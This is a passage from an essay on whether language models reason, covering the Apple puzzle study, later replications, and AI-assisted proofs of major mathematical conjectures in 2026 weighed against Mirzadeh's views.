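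This account explains less well why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. If errors depended only on how far the model had got, the extra disks should not have made early errors more likely. Perhaps Claude looked for shortcuts when it faced 4,095 moves, as R1 did when it faced 1,023. It is also hard to tell how reliable the observation is because, as Khan and colleagues complain, the Apple paper gives no margins of error.

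### Does writing a program count?

Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that writing a program to solve the puzzle doesn't test reasoning, because programs for Tower of Hanoi are common and probably appear in the training data. They compare the models to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software can give the answer. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

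That reply is more convincing for Tower of Hanoi, where the program is a textbook exercise, than as a general rule. Khan and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, the same Python tool and a river puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat. Both started from a faulty plan. GPT-4o ran its plan and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini simulated its plan, found that it failed, and replaced it with one that worked. Since both had the same tool, the difference lay in how they used it, and noticing that a plan has failed is surely part of reasoning. However, this is a single comparison.

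Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has long disputed that larger language models will lead to general intelligence, took Apple's side. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he accepts that the paper should have addressed the output limit, but notes that eight disks need only 255 moves. He argues that if models can solve the puzzles only by writing code, this supports his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He answers the objection that people also fail at long puzzles by saying that we build machines to do what we can't, and that calculators don't make arithmetical errors. He finds it ominous that a model can reliably solve the puzzle with six disks but collapse with eight, because users can't know in advance where it will fail.

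Marcus is right that this makes a model hard to trust with a long task if nothing checks its work. But his comparison with calculators is about reliability, which is different from reasoning. A calculator is reliable without reasoning, and a person who reasons well can still make a mistake in 255 moves.

### The same puzzles with other models

To test whether answer length alone explained the failures, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached. They otherwise reused Apple's prompts with small changes, and ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The Decoder describes the results as reasonably good up to seven disks. At about eight, the model failed consistently, much as in the Apple study. Two copies of the model taking turns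 did worse, struggling from four disks on and usually making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

These results suggest that the models had trouble keeping to a plan as well as writing long answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues removed both difficulties in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model not specially trained to reason, without tools. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return only the next move and the resulting position. Software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error.

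Voting was essential for a million moves, but it matters less at the puzzle sizes where Apple found that models collapsed. Short answers were wrong about once in a thousand, and at that rate a run of 255 moves would succeed 77% of the time without voting. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so even a small model can work out single moves in puzzles far beyond the point of collapse. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so their success is not evidence that the model could have planned the solution itself.

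River Crossing is the better evidence for Apple's case, since 11 crossings leave little room for small errors to build up. Shojaee and colleagues quote part of Claude's reasoning on the two-pair version, where it wrongly flags a legal crossing as a violation. That looks like a failure to apply the rules rather than a slip late in a long list of moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with river puzzles for a two-seat boat, which most of the models Apple tested failed with three pairs. With a four-seat boat, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which take nearly 200 crossings. These large puzzles are easy once the solver sees that one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so that no actor is ever without his agent. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences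 of crossings work. o4-mini also failed the five-pair version when Khan and colleagues took away its tools, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles like this one logically impossible.

The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard a river puzzle is, and the failure at three pairs was a weakness of particular models, not of reasoning models as a class. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't show the limits of current models.

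## Have later results in mathematics answered Mirzadeh's doubts?

Later results have partly answered Mirzadeh's doubts. AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, which is strong evidence against the claim that language models only replay solutions from their training data. But Mirzadeh also holds that a system can achieve a great deal without being intelligent, and the proofs are weaker evidence against that.

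### Intelligence and achievement

Mirzadeh drew this distinction in a March 2025 interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The episode notes, Metacast's *GSMSymbolic paper* (2025), give it as the main theme, with chess as an early example. According to summaries of the conversation, he said that grandmasters use chess programs to develop theory, not to memorise moves. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, discovered strategies nobody had seen before, but that knowledge did not carry over beyond the game. A person can take a principle such as controlling the centre of the board and apply it to something quite different. Mirzadeh thinks current AI lacks this capacity for abstraction because of how it is built.

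Mirzadeh also argued that because language models are trained to lower their cross-entropy, a measure of how badly they predict text, they learn the distribution of their training text and by construction can't reason beyond it. Notes on a talk by the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, published by Princeton (2025), define cross-entropy as the average logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With base-2 logarithms, a word given a probability of 1/2 scores 1, and a word given a probability of 1/8 scores 3.

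That doesn't follow from the training goal alone. The goal determines what the model has to predict but not how, and a model that can follow an argument should predict the next line of a proof better than one that can't. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which can reward correct answers instead of likely text.

Mirzadeh proposed measuring intelligence by how fast a system learns new things, not by its current score. By that measure, a pupil who masters fractions after ten examples is more intelligent than one who needs a thousand, even if both get the same mark.

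He spoke on reasoning and intelligence again at a workshop Apple held in 2025, and that December he and Farajtabar gave a talk, *Beyond Benchmarks*, at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They write in the abstract that true reasoning involves solving novel problems, breaking them into steps, generalising to new contexts, recombining partial results and generating novel hypotheses, and that current systems "largely lack" these capabilities. They distinguish reasoning from recalling knowledge, using tools and acting as an agent, and they emphasise how a model solves a problem as well as what it answers.

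Mirzadeh does not seem to have commented publicly on the proofs of 2026, so it isn't known whether they have changed his mind.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 has a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, independently of the others. The hypothesis is that the true number of primes up to n never differs from the number expected on this basis by much more than √n. Up to one million, the expected number is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. The difference of about 129 is well below √n, which is 1,000.

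An earlier attempt had failed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described how an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the problem. Claude didn't solve it but made progress on a related one, and recommended that a human number theorist check its findings. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the work.

One of the two, Levent Alpöge, released a full proof on 20 November, which he had developed with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities released a certificate of correctness, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

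Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge set the direction, which was to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and found the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument uses multiplicity (the number of times a root is repeated), which has no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum over the first million numbers would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

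The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) automated more of the work by building a system that ran many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and that Lean accepted it.

The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is the change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives the example

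f = 0.1 + 0.5x<sub>4</sub> + 0.2x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + 0.1x<sub>3</sub>.

Flipping x<sub>4</sub> always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.5² = 0.25. Flipping x<sub>1</sub> changes f by 0.2, but only when x<sub>2</sub> is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.2² ÷ 2 = 0.02. According to the conjecture, some variable always has at least a certain influence, and that minimum depends on the polynomial's degree and how much its value varies, but not on the number of variables. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

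PSI acknowledges that the proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the new proof and told PSI that it extends several lines of work and combines them "in a rather magical way".

OpenAI's systems settled a question about how quickly matrices, which are grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The school method for two n × n grids takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and many researchers came to believe it could reach 2. OpenAI proved in October that the exponent can be lowered to 9/4, and in November that it can go no lower. For grids with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 9/4 means roughly a billion steps instead of the school method's trillion, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more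 surprised by the November result, because he had never expected any limit above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

Also in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s, on the same day. The conjecture concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a power of the grid's size, and the conjecture is that this isn't true of the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different lower limits on the operations needed for the permanent, which suggests that they took different routes.

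### Do the proofs meet his own standard?

GSM-Symbolic's definition of reasoning requires logical steps towards a novel goal. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture meet this definition. Software has checked the steps, and no model could have recalled either proof from its training data, because nobody had published one.

Unpublished work might still leak. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, mathematicians were already trading rumours about where it had come from. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, but it is unlikely to be the source of Claude's proof. Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct approach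 and says that, by Masullo's own account, it is far from ready.

The results also match much of the longer list from the December talk. PSI's system recombined partial results from several fields. The Riemann proof applied Stepanov's idea in a new setting, which is close to what Mirzadeh found missing in AlphaZero, although Alpöge deserves part of the credit because he found the analogy. There is less evidence of novel hypotheses, since people had posed all of these problems. Claude's suggestion of √X is one example, and the exponent 9/4 may be another, because most experts had a different value in mind.

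Mirzadeh could still call all this pattern matching, since he and his colleagues accept that models can match fairly abstract sequences of steps. Human mathematicians reuse old methods too. But if pattern matching can produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, being restricted to it is not much of a limit.

The proofs don't show that he was wrong about the models he tested in 2024, which were far weaker. They are stronger evidence against his argument in the interview, which was about how language models are made and so should apply to later ones too. He could answer that reinforcement learning has changed the systems enough that the argument no longer applies, but that would mean the obstacle was less fundamental than he suggested.

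### Replies open to him

Mirzadeh might reply that a proof is an achievement, which is different from understanding. This reply is the closest to what he has already said, though he has not applied the distinction to these results. A system might prove a theorem without gaining an understanding that it could use elsewhere, just as AlphaZero's discoveries stayed in chess. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, had a similar complaint about OpenAI's proof of it. In a message that her husband quotes in Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that much of the proof was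 unclear and that it mentioned earlier work without proper discussion.

Poor writing is weak evidence of poor reasoning, though. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof made sense to experts, who wrote a shorter exposition of it within days of the announcement.

He could also say that the model did not do all the work. He and Farajtabar have said that reasoning is different from tool use, and giving some of the credit to search and proof checkers would be a small step from that view, though he hasn't taken it publicly. Aaronson (2026) lends this reply some support in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, where he says he doesn't know how much PSI's surrounding software contributed compared with the model.

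Search and checking can't explain everything, however. A proof that required only 30 decisions with ten options each would have 10<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 30 trillion years to try them all. Lean can reject an invalid step but not a valid step that leads nowhere, so something in the system has to choose promising steps, and the model is the obvious candidate. Mathematicians also try things, check them and discard most of them.

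A third reply is that success on hard problems doesn't guarantee reliability on easy ones. This follows from Mirzadeh's papers, although he hasn't made the argument about the proofs. In the puzzle study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a long puzzle but failed a much shorter one. As of 20 November, Aaronson knew of several AI results that had to be retracted, none of which had a Lean certificate. So the systems still produced false proofs, which a checker or an expert had to catch.

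There has been progress on this too. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, an OpenAI model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Two of its developers discussed with Scientific American why this was a step towards models that don't make things up. In the 2026 replication of GSM-NoOp, strong models lost almost no accuracy when the added statement was clearly irrelevant. As with the puzzles, a model can also be unreliable and still be reasoning.

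### Judging a system by what it can do

Aaronson takes the opposing view. His headline refers to "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 that implies language models merely repeat their training data. Some readers objected that he had insulted the systems, and he had to explain that he was being ironic. He thinks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the label absurd. Arora had already argued in 2025, before any of these proofs, that models can do more than average past writing or mimic particular authors.

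Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He adds that people could suspect AI of solving earlier famous problems only because they happened to suit it, but that this is harder to say of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem.

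Sceptics of fast AI progress, such as Gary Marcus, have used the puzzle paper to support their case, but Mirzadeh has no known public position on AI risk.

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "reasoning", which no experiment will settle, but the two sides should also expect different results. If the systems match patterns, they should do better on problems that resemble published work than on equally hard problems that don't. If they have a general ability to reason, the resemblance should matter less. To test this, researchers would need a full list of the problems AI companies have tried, including those their systems failed to solve. Anthropic reported Claude's failure in August. But when OpenAI released 372 results in October, Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture wasn't among them and could only assume that the company had tried it.

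A more direct test would use Mirzadeh's own measure of intelligence. Mathematicians could invent a small theory with no existing literature, give a system the definitions and a few worked examples, and count how many more examples it needed before it could prove new theorems without a proof checker. If it needed very few, Mirzadeh would have to call it intelligent. If it needed thousands, he would have good evidence that achievement doesn't imply intelligence, even for a system that had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.
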